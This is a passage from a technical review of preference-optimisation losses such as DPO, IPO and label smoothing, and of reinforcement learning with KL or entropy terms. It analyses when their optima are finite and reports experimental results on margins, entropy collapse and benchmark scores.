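| Losing responses | −26.35 | Divided by about 280 billion |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 | Divided by about 920 billion |
| The model's most likely output | +5.85 | Multiplied by about 350 |

The winner's log-odds against the loser rose by 14.45, as DPO's loss rewards, but the winner also became much less likely, with its log-probability falling by 11.90. For a response of 100 tokens, that fall would mean that each token lost about 11 per cent of its probability on average, which is hard to notice token by token.

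In this run, the probability moved to outputs that were already likely. This result is consistent with the proofs that DPO leaves much of the policy underdetermined, but it does not follow from them.

In other runs from the same study, similar margins also came with very different changes in the winner's log-probability. IPO, whose loss has a finite target, raised the winner's log-odds by 8.48 and lowered its log-probability by only 0.95. DPO after additional supervised training raised the log-odds by 8.86 but lowered the log-probability by 12.20. The smaller drop under IPO was therefore not due only to a smaller margin. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, however, winners' log-probabilities fell about as much under IPO as under DPO. IPO's target in those runs was very distant, which may explain the difference.

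### A gradient that appears to explode

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, propose that DPO's gradients make the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses fall together. They differentiate the loss with respect to each probability. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative with respect to it grows without limit if β is below 1, while the derivative for the preferred response approaches zero. They conclude that training increasingly suppresses rejected responses and stops improving preferred ones.

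The calculation is correct, but the derivative explodes because it is taken with respect to probability. Training changes a network's logits, and a logit's effect on a tiny probability is also tiny. With respect to the two log-probabilities, the derivatives have the same size, βσ(−m), and both shrink as the margin grows. The effect that winning and losing responses have on each other through shared weights can explain why winners fall, but the imbalance that Yan and colleagues describe can't by itself.

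Yan and colleagues trained a three-layer network for 2,000 epochs on four prompts, with ten possible responses to each. The preferred responses first became more likely and then less likely, while unlabelled responses gained probability. In the bag-of-words example, the preferred response's probability also peaks early. The effects were milder when the starting policy gave both labelled responses a high probability, as it would if it had generated them itself. Yan and colleagues say the test exaggerates what happens in real language models.

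### How far DPO stops from the boundary

The Pythia run ended well before its loss approached zero. If β was 0.1, a common setting, an increase of 14.45 in the log-odds gives a margin m of about 1.4. A pair with that margin has a loss of 0.21 and a gradient weight σ(−m) of 0.19, down from 0.5 at the start, so more training could still have moved the policy considerably. DPO's fitted probability that people prefer the winner is only 0.81 at that margin, although the policy's odds of producing the winner instead of the loser have grown nearly two-millionfold.

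A moderate margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has stayed near the reference. Practical damage can also occur early, as it did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

Longer DPO training can also coincide with better benchmark scores. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports Mistral-7B's average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge after training with plain DPO. The average was 24.26 after a one-epoch run and 36.84 after a two-epoch run. Rebalancing the updates to preferred and rejected responses raised the one-epoch average to 36.44 but hardly changed the two-epoch average.

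This is useful evidence against a general rule of stopping DPO after one epoch. It doesn't show that larger margins improve a model, because a second epoch may also change the learning-rate schedule. The benchmarks score correct answers, so they might not detect a fall in the probability of preferred responses or a loss of variety.

### Reinforcement learning and entropy

Training against a program that checks answers can remove most of the variety in a policy's outputs within a few dozen steps. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The average entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. The training reward kept rising after that.

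The estimated change in entropy per step was strongly negative at first and then approached zero. The proofs imply that entropy should fall in this way when reward is used without a KL penalty. The levelling off fits the result that a policy with little entropy also has a small gradient.

A policy with low entropy per token can still produce many different responses, because a response's entropy is the sum over its tokens. At 0.25 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has an entropy of 250. At 0.01 per token, the total is 10, the same as for an even choice among about 22,000 responses. A policy may therefore be some way from deterministic even when its per-token entropy curve looks flat against the axis.

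Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that an update raises the probability of tokens that lead to better-than-average rewards. Entropy falls if those tokens are already likely, because the distribution becomes more concentrated, but rises at first if they are unlikely.

Suppose one of two tokens earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. If the rewarded token starts with a probability of 0.9, training lowers entropy. If it starts at 0.1, entropy initially rises, at the same rate, because the token's probability moves towards 0.5, where entropy is highest. Early entropy loss is therefore partly a sign that the model already favoured the rewarded answers.

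### Repeated updates, clipping and rounding

Generating new responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often update the policy several times on the same batch. The later updates are off-policy because the current policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Petrenko and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require an agent to use software tools. Training with GRPO, which made two passes over each batch, reduced entropy by nearly 90 per cent. Training with RLOO, which compares each response with the others for the same prompt and makes only one update per batch, reduced it considerably less.

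Xu and colleagues found no such advantage from making fewer updates. Entropy fell almost identically whether GRPO made eight updates per batch or one. However, their single-update version used a learning rate 2.83 times higher, which may have offset the benefit. The starting model may also matter. Petrenko and colleagues expect even strictly on-policy training to reduce entropy when a model already favours the rewarded answers, and Xu and colleagues started with a model specialised in mathematics and trained it on mathematics.

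Clipping limits the effect of repeated updates, which slows the approach to the boundary but does not give the objective a finite optimum. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction since the batch was generated, often 20 per cent, the objective stops pushing it further in that direction. Petrenko and colleagues give a bound of 20 per cent on the entropy that a policy within those limits can lose per batch. Eleven such losses in a row would remove more than 90 per cent of the original entropy.

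Xu and colleagues found that the upper limit tended to stop tokens whose further rise in probability would have increased entropy, while the lower limit tended to stop tokens whose further fall would have reduced it. Raising only the upper limit, from 20 to 28 per cent, therefore preserved more entropy, though the entropy then fluctuated.

Numerical rounding can also change the result. Many training systems store log-probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding makes the ratio of new to old probability too large on average, so tokens reach the upper clipping limit too early. When they fixed the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose instead of collapsing as it had before.

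The proof probably doesn't explain an effect that large. With independent rounding errors, the average bias for log-probabilities between −8 and −16 is only about 0.03 per cent, although individual ratios can be off by about 6 per cent. The experiment changed both the rounding and the number format, so it doesn't separate their effects, but it shows that some reported entropy collapse may come from the software rather than the objective.

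### Accuracy after entropy has fallen

A policy can lose nearly all its entropy and still score well. The table shows the average accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Entropy in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.25 | 21.2% | 36.4% |
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Near zero | 45.5% | 44.8% |
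| GRPO, one update per batch | Near zero | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | Partly preserved | 49.8% | 49.1% |

Single-update GRPO did slightly better than the version that preserved more entropy. Fewer off-policy updates seem to have helped accuracy in a way that entropy doesn't measure. The researchers saved each policy every ten steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. Each score is therefore close to its run's peak and doesn't show any later decline.

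Petrenko and colleagues found a stronger link between entropy and accuracy. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training tended to score higher on new tasks, especially on AppWorld. A drop in entropy only in the last steps made little difference. These results are correlations across methods that also differed in other ways. Still, they suggest that entropy matters mainly while a policy still has new solutions to find.

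The drawback of a collapsed policy was clearer when training continued on a different task. Petrenko and colleagues took models trained on mathematics and trained them on AppWorld, and vice versa. Models trained with GRPO learned the second task less well than models that had kept their entropy. A policy near the boundary can be good at its current task and still be a poor starting point for the next one. But RLOO got the best result without explicit entropy control, solving 79 per cent of AppWorld's normal test tasks with the more precise number format.

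### Unlearning runs

Gradient ascent on unwanted texts can ruin a model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared it with negative preference optimisation (NPO) on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about invented authors. Models trained with gradient ascent often produced gibberish, while those trained with NPO gave more sensible answers. With NPO-based methods, the researchers got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas existing methods struggled to forget a tenth of it.

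The difference matches the proof that models drift much more slowly under NPO, so a developer has more time to stop training before the model breaks down.

### What published recipes specify

Developers usually justify one epoch of reward-model training by pointing to overfitting. Four reports describe their choices as follows.

| Report | Epochs | Learning rate | Reason or stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
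| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Validation loss worsened with more epochs |
| *A Long Way to Go* | Usually 1–2 | 10⁻⁵ | Stop when held-out accuracy no longer rises |
| *Command A* | 1 in the first of two stages | At most 4 × 10⁻⁵, then 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Performance collapsed on repeated data |
| *RLBFF* (2025) | 1 | Best of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Earlier reports of overfitting |

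Cohere trained in two stages, which is one way to train for longer without repeating data. The first stage used about four million lower-quality comparisons that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used a much smaller batch size and learning rate. If the labels are fresh in both stages, the argument about the first pass applies to both.

*RLBFF* extended the one-epoch limit on its Bradley–Terry models to its other reward models with a single numerical output, to make the comparison fair. This equalises the amount of training, but it may stop some losses further from their best point than others. A loss with a finite optimum could benefit from more epochs, and this comparison wouldn't reveal it.

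Training recipes for policies often include choosing a checkpoint. *RewardBench 2* followed an earlier recipe for its PPO runs, with a KL coefficient β of 0.05 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and took the best intermediate checkpoint across various settings. Mouiche and Bahi used a similar learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and trained for five to six epochs.

Some developers omit the KL penalty from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Petrenko and colleagues attribute this to evidence that the penalty limits how much a policy can learn. Omitting it is reasonable when the checker is reliable and the policy has only one task to learn. However, the objective then has no finite optimum, leaving clipping, the learning rate and the stopping time to limit how much the policy changes.

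### Flawed rewards

A policy can get worse because its reward is wrong, even when the training objective has a finite optimum. Hong and colleagues trained a policy against one of their reward models with a KL penalty. The policy's scores from that reward model kept rising, but its scores from the model that defined the true preferences stalled in the second half of the run. Because the penalty gives the objective a finite optimum, the stall suggests errors in the reward model, although excessive margins may have contributed to those errors earlier.

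Many such errors concern features that people only sometimes prefer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of the answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that knowing who wrote a response helped to predict their reward models' behaviour. In PRISM, where responses came from 21 language models, the reward models favoured the styles of models that users had generally liked, and had to memorise the cases where a user preferred a response from a less popular model. In Community, memorisation was unusually high for users with less education. The researchers could not explain this by English proficiency or topic. The clearest difference was that nearly all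 these users were recruited in a second round.

A finite optimum wouldn't remove these biases. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers. With unlimited labels, the optimal reward margin is finite, at ln 1.5 (about 0.41), but still favours the longer answer. A policy trained on that reward at β = 0.1 would multiply the longer answer's odds by about 58. Stopping training early would reduce this effect, but the policy would also learn less from the accurate part of the reward.

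## Changes to the loss that restore an optimum

Developers can change the loss so that training converges to a finite point, rather than relying on early stopping to limit the margins. Some changes set a finite target for the winner's odds against the loser but don't constrain the other responses. Others act on the probabilities themselves, and several of these have a single optimal policy that still lies on the boundary, where at least one response has zero probability. The simplest test of these changes uses one labelled pair and a policy with a separate logit for each response.

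### Finite targets for the margin

Let h be the rise in the winner's log-odds against the loser since the start of training, so that DPO's margin is m = βh. IPO replaces the logistic loss with

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the winner's odds by about 148.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues obtain this target by replacing DPO's unbounded log-odds reward with a bounded one. IPO's reward for a response is the probability that people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, which can't exceed 1. In sampled data, each pair counts twice, once in each order. The target for h is 1/τ with the winner first and 0 with the loser first, so the loss is lowest halfway between them, at 1/(2τ).

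IPO's total loss is a sum of squares in the logits, so it has a finite minimum whatever the labels are. The logistic loss has one only under Ford's condition, which requires wins in both directions. If the comparisons link all possible responses, IPO's minimum also determines the policy. If only one pair among many responses is compared, the minimum determines only the odds between those two.

The squared loss penalises margins above the target as well as below it, so adding a label can weaken a preference that the label supports. Suppose response A is preferred to B, and B to C, and the reference policy gives all three equal probability. At the optimum, A's log-odds against C are twice the target. Adding a label that prefers A to C lowers them to four-thirds of the target. Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for chains of any length.

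Label smoothing uses the soft labels introduced earlier, with a target of 1 − ε for the winner:

(1 − ε) ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ε ln(1 + e^m).

If the logistic loss is label-smoothed with flip probability ε, its minimum is at a margin of m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is ln 9, or about 2.2, at ε = 0.1. An L2 penalty on the margin instead adds (λ/2)m² to the unsmoothed loss. The minimum is then where σ(−m) = λm, which gives m ≈ 3.4 at λ = 0.01.

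The table compares the optimal rise in the winner's log-odds at β = 0.1 for a pair with one label and for a pair on which five annotators split four to one.

| Loss | One label | Four to one |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss alone | No finite optimum | 13.9 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 22 | 10.5 |
| L2 penalty on the margin, λ = 0.01 | 34 | 13.1 |

A finite optimum can still be too far away for training to reach. A rise of 22 multiplies the winner's odds by 3.6 billion. In the Pythia run described earlier, DPO stopped at an average rise of 14.45, so if β was 0.1, the targets set by label smoothing and the L2 penalty at these settings would both have been out of reach. The L2 penalty hardly affects the pair with mixed labels, because its slope λm is small at moderate margins. Label smoothing lowers that pair's target by a quarter.

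With many pairs and a linear reward model, label smoothing and the L2 penalty both guarantee a finite minimum, because each pair's loss grows without limit as its margin goes to plus or minus infinity. With a neural network, both keep the margins finite, but the weights could grow without limit if the network can approach the margins that minimize the loss without reaching them.

An L2 penalty on the change in the weights guarantees that the total loss has a minimum at finite weights, provided the original loss is continuous in the weights and bounded below. If each response has its own logit, the total loss is also strictly convex, so only one policy minimizes it, and the logits of unlabelled responses stay at their initial values. With a real network, the loss may have several minima.

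### Distillation from a reward model

Another way to get a finite target is to take it from a separately trained reward model. Fisch and colleagues train the policy on the loss

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh)²,

where h now refers to y₁ against y₂. If the reward model scores the two responses 1 apart and β is 0.1, the best h is 10. With every reward gap fixed at 1, the loss becomes IPO with τ = β/2.

Their Theorem 1 states that, if the training pairs cover all possible responses and the rewards are finite, every minimiser is also an optimal RLHF policy for the same reward and β. With fewer pairs, the loss determines only the ratios of probabilities between responses that the pairs link. Adding pairs is easier with distillation than with methods that need preference labels, because developers can sample new responses and score them with the reward model.

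Fisch and colleagues argue that any reward model with real-valued outputs avoids DPO's infinite margins. They are right, but if the reward model learned from one label per pair, the gaps between its rewards depend on when its training stopped. Distillation lets developers limit the rewards before they train the policy, but they still have to choose the limit.

One reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also propose training against several. Their pessimistic objective maximises the policy's improvement over the reference policy, measured under the reward model that gives the smallest improvement, minus a KL penalty. Their Theorem 2 shows that the solution is the policy with the smallest forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), among the optimal RLHF policies for each reward model.

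The theorem needs the set of reward models to contain the averages of its members, a condition its statement omits. Suppose one model gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and the reference policy picks each response half the time. Any move away from the reference then lowers the expected reward under one of the models, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference. The reference isn't optimal for either model alone, but it is optimal for their average, which rewards both responses equally.

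### Labels that change during training

Iterative data smoothing, the method of Zhu and colleagues, moves every label part of the way towards the model's predicted probability after each update of the rewards. For one isolated pair, let q be the average label, which starts as the share of annotators who chose the first response. With small steps, the margin and the average label obey

dm/dt = a(q − σ(m)) and dq/dt = b(σ(m) − q),

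where a and b set the speeds of the two updates.

The quantity q + (b/a)m therefore stays constant. Both updates stop when q = σ(m), and if q started at q₀ and the margin at 0, this happens where

σ(m) + (b/a)m = q₀.

This is exactly the condition for minimizing the logistic loss plus an L2 penalty on the margin with coefficient λ = b/a. If the labels move at a hundredth of the margin's speed, one label gives a margin of 3.4 and a four-to-one split gives 1.3.

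The speed a is proportional to the number of times a pair appears in the data, so rare pairs get a heavier penalty. If λ is 0.01 for a pair with a thousand comparisons, it is 10 for a pair with only one, and the rarer pair's margin stops at 0.05. This is how the method would handle the three-armed bandit, in which a single unlucky label can reverse the choice of arm.

Zhu and colleagues reach a different end point in their Theorem 3.3, where the only resting point is a margin of 0 with a label of one half. The useful estimate would then appear only for a limited time. But their equations move the minority's labels towards one minus the model's prediction, while their algorithm moves every label towards the prediction itself. Even under their equations, a unanimous pair comes to rest at the finite margin given above, not at 0. The small-step calculation doesn't cover their neural-network runs,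 which used a label step of 0.7.

### A Bayesian reward model

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to output a distribution over the preference probability z instead of a single estimate. The network reads some labelled comparisons in its prompt, then gives a Beta distribution for a new pair. This distribution has mean μ = σ(u(w) − u(l)), where u is the network's score for a response, and a concentration c that is higher when the network is more confident. The loss is

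−E[ln z] + λ·KL(Beta(μc, (1 − μ)c) ‖ Beta(a₀, b₀)),

where Beta(a₀, b₀) is a prior that expresses beliefs before any label.

Their Theorem 3.2 states that this loss has exactly one minimiser:

c = a₀ + b₀ + 1/λ and μ = (a₀ + 1/λ)/(a₀ + b₀ + 1/λ).

The result is Bayes' rule with the label counted 1/λ times. The KL term makes the optimum finite because, at any fixed concentration, it grows without limit as the mean approaches 1. With a uniform prior, a₀ = b₀ = 1, the best margin is ln(1 + 1/λ), which is 0.69 at λ = 1 and 2.4 at λ = 0.1. The researchers divide λ by the number of comparisons in the prompt. If λ starts at 1, the best margin rises from 0.69 with one comparison to 2.8 with sixteen.

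For a single label, these margins equal those from label smoothing with ε = 1/(2 + 1/λ). The theorem assumes that μ and c are free for each pair, and it leaves the scores u underdetermined, since adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Hong and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee against reward over-optimisation, but the finite margin it guarantees can still favour the wrong response.

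### Forward KL from the reference

To determine the whole policy, a loss has to depend on more than the winner's odds against the loser. Fisch and colleagues add a forward KL penalty to DPO:

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + γ·KL(π_ref‖π).

If the reference gives every response some probability, the penalty goes to infinity as any response's probability goes to zero, so the optimum can't be on the boundary. The loss is also strictly convex in the logits, apart from the constant that softmax ignores, so exactly one policy is optimal. Setting its slope to zero gives

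π(w) = π_ref(w) + (β/γ)σ(−m) and π(l) = π_ref(l) − (β/γ)σ(−m).

All other responses keep their reference probabilities, so any probability the winner gains comes from the loser. With three equally likely responses and β = γ = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.53 for the winner, 0.13 for the loser and 0.33 for the unlabelled response, which gives a margin of ln 4.

The example is misleading for long responses. Forward KL weights each response by its reference probability, which may be about e^(−100) for a long answer. The winner can gain at most that much probability from the loser, so at β = 0.1 and γ = 0.001 the best margin is about 105, which requires the log-odds to rise by roughly 1,050. The optimum is finite, but no ordinary training run would reach it. Sharing weights between responses may make the penalty more effective in a real network, but the existence proof doesn't show this.

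Fisch and colleagues analyse a version that computes the penalty only on the labelled responses and gives each of them full weight. For a fixed winner's probability, the best margin is then ln(β/γ − 1), or 4.6 at the same settings, unless the probabilities would sum to more than 1. But if both probabilities can change, raising them by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing the margin. The probabilities of unlabelled responses therefore go to zero, and the optimum is on the boundary again. A fixed sample of reference responses has the same problem, because the penalty doesn't cover responses outside the sample. Drawing fresh samples throughout training avoids this on average.

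### Losses that start from the preferences

Hu and colleagues use forward KL too, but remove the reference policy from the preference term. Their compositional loss is

ln(1 + π(l)/π(w)) + λ·KL(π_ref‖π).

Existence and uniqueness follow from the same argument as for DPO with forward KL. So does the remote optimum for a long response.

With only two possible responses, A and B, the optimum is a weighted average:

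π(A) = (s + λπ_ref(A))/(1 + λ),

where s is the share of labels that favour A. With one label for A, an even reference and λ = 1, the policy produces A 75 per cent of the time. As λ goes to zero it matches the labels, and as λ grows it approaches the reference.

The change also affects prompts on which the reference already matches people's preferences. Suppose people prefer A 80 per cent of the time and the reference produces it 80 per cent of the time. With unlimited labels and β = 1, DPO multiplies the reference odds of A by 4, so the trained policy produces A 94 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues' loss leaves the policy at 80 per cent for every λ. They prove that a broad family of losses, which includes DPO and IPO, can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without worsening it on some prompts where the reference is already ideal, meaning that it matches the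 preference frequencies. The ideal policy in this example still gives the less popular answer 20 per cent of the time, so a developer who wants the more popular answer every time would not count DPO's shift as a defect.

Their regression loss gives the odds a finite target directly:

(π(w)/(π(w) + π(l)) − [λρ + 1 − λ])²,

where ρ is the first ratio computed for the reference policy, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the target is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. With one pair, this loss determines only those odds, however many other responses the policy can produce.

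### Constraints on the labelled pair

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025), a later version of *C-3DPO*, shows that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the labelled responses. Under that objective, a labelled response ends up with at most 37 per cent of its reference probability if some unlabelled response has an equal or higher reward. The paper suggests that this limit helps explain why winners become less likely. The argument is only suggestive, because the same loss also follows from the ordinary RLHF objective, which has no such limit.

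Their remedy limits how far the pair's probabilities can move together. The logarithmic version adds the penalty

λ[ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) + ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))]²

to DPO. The penalty is zero when the winner's probability rises by the same factor as the loser's falls. This keeps the loser's probability above zero, because the winner's can't rise beyond 1 to compensate for an unlimited fall.

With a single hard label, however, the loss still has no finite optimum. As long as an unlabelled response has any probability left, using it to raise the winner's probability and lowering the loser's by the same factor reduces the DPO loss without changing the penalty. For three equally likely responses with β = λ = 1, training moves the probabilities toward 0.88 for the winner, 0.12 for the loser and 0 for the unlabelled response. At λ = 0.0002, the value that Asadi and colleagues used in their experiments,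 the winner's probability would approach 0.998.

An alternative version keeps the sum π(w) + π(l) at its reference value. The loser's probability can then go to zero while the winner gains that probability, so the limit in the same example is 0.67, 0 and 0.33. If there are several unlabelled responses, the constraint preserves only their total probability.

With label smoothing, both versions have a finite optimum for the pair's probabilities, provided those probabilities can satisfy the constraint. In the earlier example of soft labels, the reference probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01 and the target odds were 20 to 1. The logarithmic constraint gives about 0.063 and 0.0032, while the sum constraint gives 0.0286 and 0.0014. The odds are the same, but the winner gains much more probability under the logarithmic constraint. Neither constraint determines how the remaining probability is divided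 among other responses.

### Supervised terms and bounded DPO

A supervised term adds −α ln π(w) to the DPO loss. The total approaches zero only as the winner's probability approaches 1, so with one winner per prompt the limit is a policy that always produces the winner. This limit is still on the boundary, but it is better than many of the boundary points that DPO alone allows, because the supervised term rules out policies that mostly produce unseen text.

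The supervised term is a forward KL from the recorded winner rather than from the reference policy. Cho and colleagues point out that DPO's gradient with respect to ln π(w) has size βσ(−m), while the supervised term adds a constant α, so its pull on the winner doesn't fade as the margin m grows. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part is 20 times larger at the start, and the ratio increases with m.

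DPO-Positive subtracts λ·max(0, −β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w))) from the margin. This penalty is finite for any fixed probability of the winner, but the margin goes to infinity as the loser's probability goes to zero. The loss therefore has no finite optimum, and the winner is rare in some of its limiting policies.

Cho and colleagues' bounded DPO replaces π(l) in the margin with the mixture

λπ(l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(l).

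The mixture never falls below (1 − λ)π_ref(l), so the largest possible margin is −β ln((1 − λ)π_ref(w)). This is 1.79 when β = 1, λ = 0.5 and the reference gives the winner probability 1/3. Only the boundary policy described earlier, which always produces the winner, reaches this maximum.

The bound also limits how far the winner's probability can fall during training. If the loss on a single pair never rises above its starting value, the margin stays at or above zero, which requires π(w) to be at least (1 − λ)π_ref(w). With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so this minimum is guaranteed only if no pair's loss rises above its starting value.

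### Why reverse KL may not be enough

Adding the reverse KL penalty from RLHF to DPO can fail to restore a finite optimum when β is below 1. Let p be the probability of the losing response, and let γ be the weight of the penalty. Near p = 0, the DPO loss is close to Cp^β for a constant C > 0, while the KL penalty changes by about γp ln p. Raising p slightly from zero therefore increases the DPO loss by about Cp^β and reduces the penalty by about γp ln(1/p), which is the smaller amount when β < 1 and p is close enough to zero.

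When β is below 1, p^β shrinks more slowly than p ln(1/p), so the increase in the loss is larger than the decrease for small enough p. At β = 0.1 and p = 10^(−10), p^β is 0.1, while p ln(1/p) is about 0.000000002. Keeping the loser's probability at zero is then at least locally optimal. When β is 1 or more, the decrease is larger near zero, so the loser keeps some probability.

With three equally likely responses, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the global optimum is on the boundary. The total loss falls from 0.693 towards 0.041 as the policy's probabilities approach 0.5 for the winner, 0 for the loser and 0.5 for the unlabelled response. The penalty determines how the winner and the unlabelled response share the probability, but it doesn't keep the optimum finite. The same penalty does keep the optimum finite in RLHF, because the expected reward changes only in proportion to the probability p.

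### Reinforcement learning

As shown earlier, adding a KL penalty to reward maximisation gives a unique optimal policy with finite logits when the rewards are finite and the reference policy can produce every response. An entropy bonus, which adds η times the policy's entropy to the expected reward, does the same. The optimal policy then gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/η).

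But an entropy bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution over all responses, including gibberish. Suppose only one of the 10⁹⁴ 20-token responses in the earlier example earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. At η = 0.01, the best policy makes that response e^100 times as likely as any other, but its probability is still only about 3 × 10^(−51). With a KL penalty of the same strength and a reference policy that produces the good response once in a million attempts, the best policy produces it almost every time.

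With a KL penalty, rewards that span a range of B can change the odds between any two responses by at most a factor of e^(B/β), which is about 22,000 for B = 1 and β = 0.1. The same bound protects IPO. Bounded rewards alone don't create a finite optimum, as the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 showed.

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, change both the penalty and the way scores become probabilities. They use f-divergences, a family of measures that includes reverse KL:

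D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Given scores x(y), the policy π is chosen to maximise Σ π(y)x(y) − D_f(π‖π_ref). With reverse KL, this policy is a softmax weighted by the reference policy. If the reward objective has a penalty of βD_f with the same f, the optimum for a single prompt is at the finite scores x = r/β, where r is the reward.

Every response keeps some probability if the slope of f at zero is infinite. This is true for reverse KL and for Tsallis divergences, another part of the family, when their parameter α is below 1. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference gives them equal probability, and β = 0.1. Reverse KL leaves the worse response with a probability of 0.005 per cent, and the Tsallis divergence with α = 0.5 leaves it with 1.5 per cent. With α = 2, the slope at zero is finite and the worse response gets a probability of exactly zero.

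Labbi and colleagues also prove that the Tsallis version with α below 1 avoids the very slow convergence that softmax can cause. Their guaranteed rate worsens only polynomially with the problem's parameters, rather than exponentially as it does for softmax with entropy. The proof covers finite problems with a separate score for each choice, not language models.

Their rate constant depends on the smallest probabilities, so the proof confines training to a region where that constant stays above a positive bound. A floor on probabilities can also give plain reward maximisation an optimum, depending on how developers impose it. Restricting the logits to a bounded range creates an optimum at the edge of that range. Mixing a fixed share of the reference policy into the softmax policy keeps some probability on every response, but a larger logit gap still earns more reward, so no finite logits are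 optimal.

### Comparison of the remedies

The entries for preference losses assume one hard label and a separate logit for each response. The entries for reinforcement learning assume finitely many responses and finite rewards.

| Remedy | Finite optimum? | Policy determined? | New parameter to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Yes | Only the pair's odds | τ |
| Label smoothing | Yes | Only the pair's odds | ε |
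| L2 penalty on the margin | Yes | Only the pair's odds | Penalty weight λ |
| L2 penalty on the change in logits | Yes | Yes | Penalty weight λ |
| Distillation | Yes | Only if the scored pairs link all responses | Target reward model |
| Iterative data smoothing | Yes, with small steps | No, only the reward margin | Speed of label updates |
| Bayesian reward model | Yes | No, only the reward margin | λ and the prior |
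| DPO with exact forward KL | Yes, but remote for long responses | Yes | γ |
| Hu and colleagues' compositional loss | Yes, but remote for long responses | Yes | λ |
| Hu and colleagues' regression loss | Yes | Only the pair's odds | λ |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic | No | Yes, with unlabelled responses at zero | λ |
| C2-DPO, fixed sum | No | Only the pair's probabilities | λ |
| DPO with a supervised term | No | Yes, always the winner | α |
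| DPO-Positive | No | No | λ |
| Bounded DPO | No | Yes, always the winner | Mixing weight λ |
| DPO with reverse KL, β = γ = 0.1 | No | Yes, with the loser at zero | γ |
| Reward with an entropy bonus | Yes | Yes | η |
| Reward with a KL penalty | Yes | Yes | β |
| Bounded reward alone | No | Only if one response is best | Reward range |
| Reward with a matching f-divergence | Yes, if f has infinite slope at zero | Yes | f and β |

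## Trials of the remedies

A well-chosen learning rate, β and number of steps already regularise a DPO run. A new loss has to beat DPO tuned this way to show that a finite optimum helps, because a win over an untuned baseline may only reflect the extra tuning.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that tuning alone can have a very large effect. ASFT, one of the losses they studied, normally has no β. When they added one and tuned it on a summarisation task, ASFT's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose by 43 points. The other seven losses, once tuned, were within 2.4 points of each other on that task.

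A good baseline can also perform as well as a remedy in reinforcement learning, as GRPO with one update per batch did in the runs by Xu and colleagues.

### Eight losses with similar tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same supervised starting model with each of the eight losses for one epoch of preference training. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates. Only IPO and Cal-DPO set a finite target for the odds of the winning response against the losing one. Cal-DPO does this with squared penalties, added to the DPO loss, that pull each response's log-probability towards its own target.

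The table groups the losses as the paper does. Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while pointwise losses have separate terms for each score. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests on which a judge model compares answers.

| Loss | Group | Summaries, Llama 3B (wins) | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B (wins) | Mathematics, Qwen 7B (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
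| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 30.0% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 29.7% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 28.4% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 29.4% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 29.0% |

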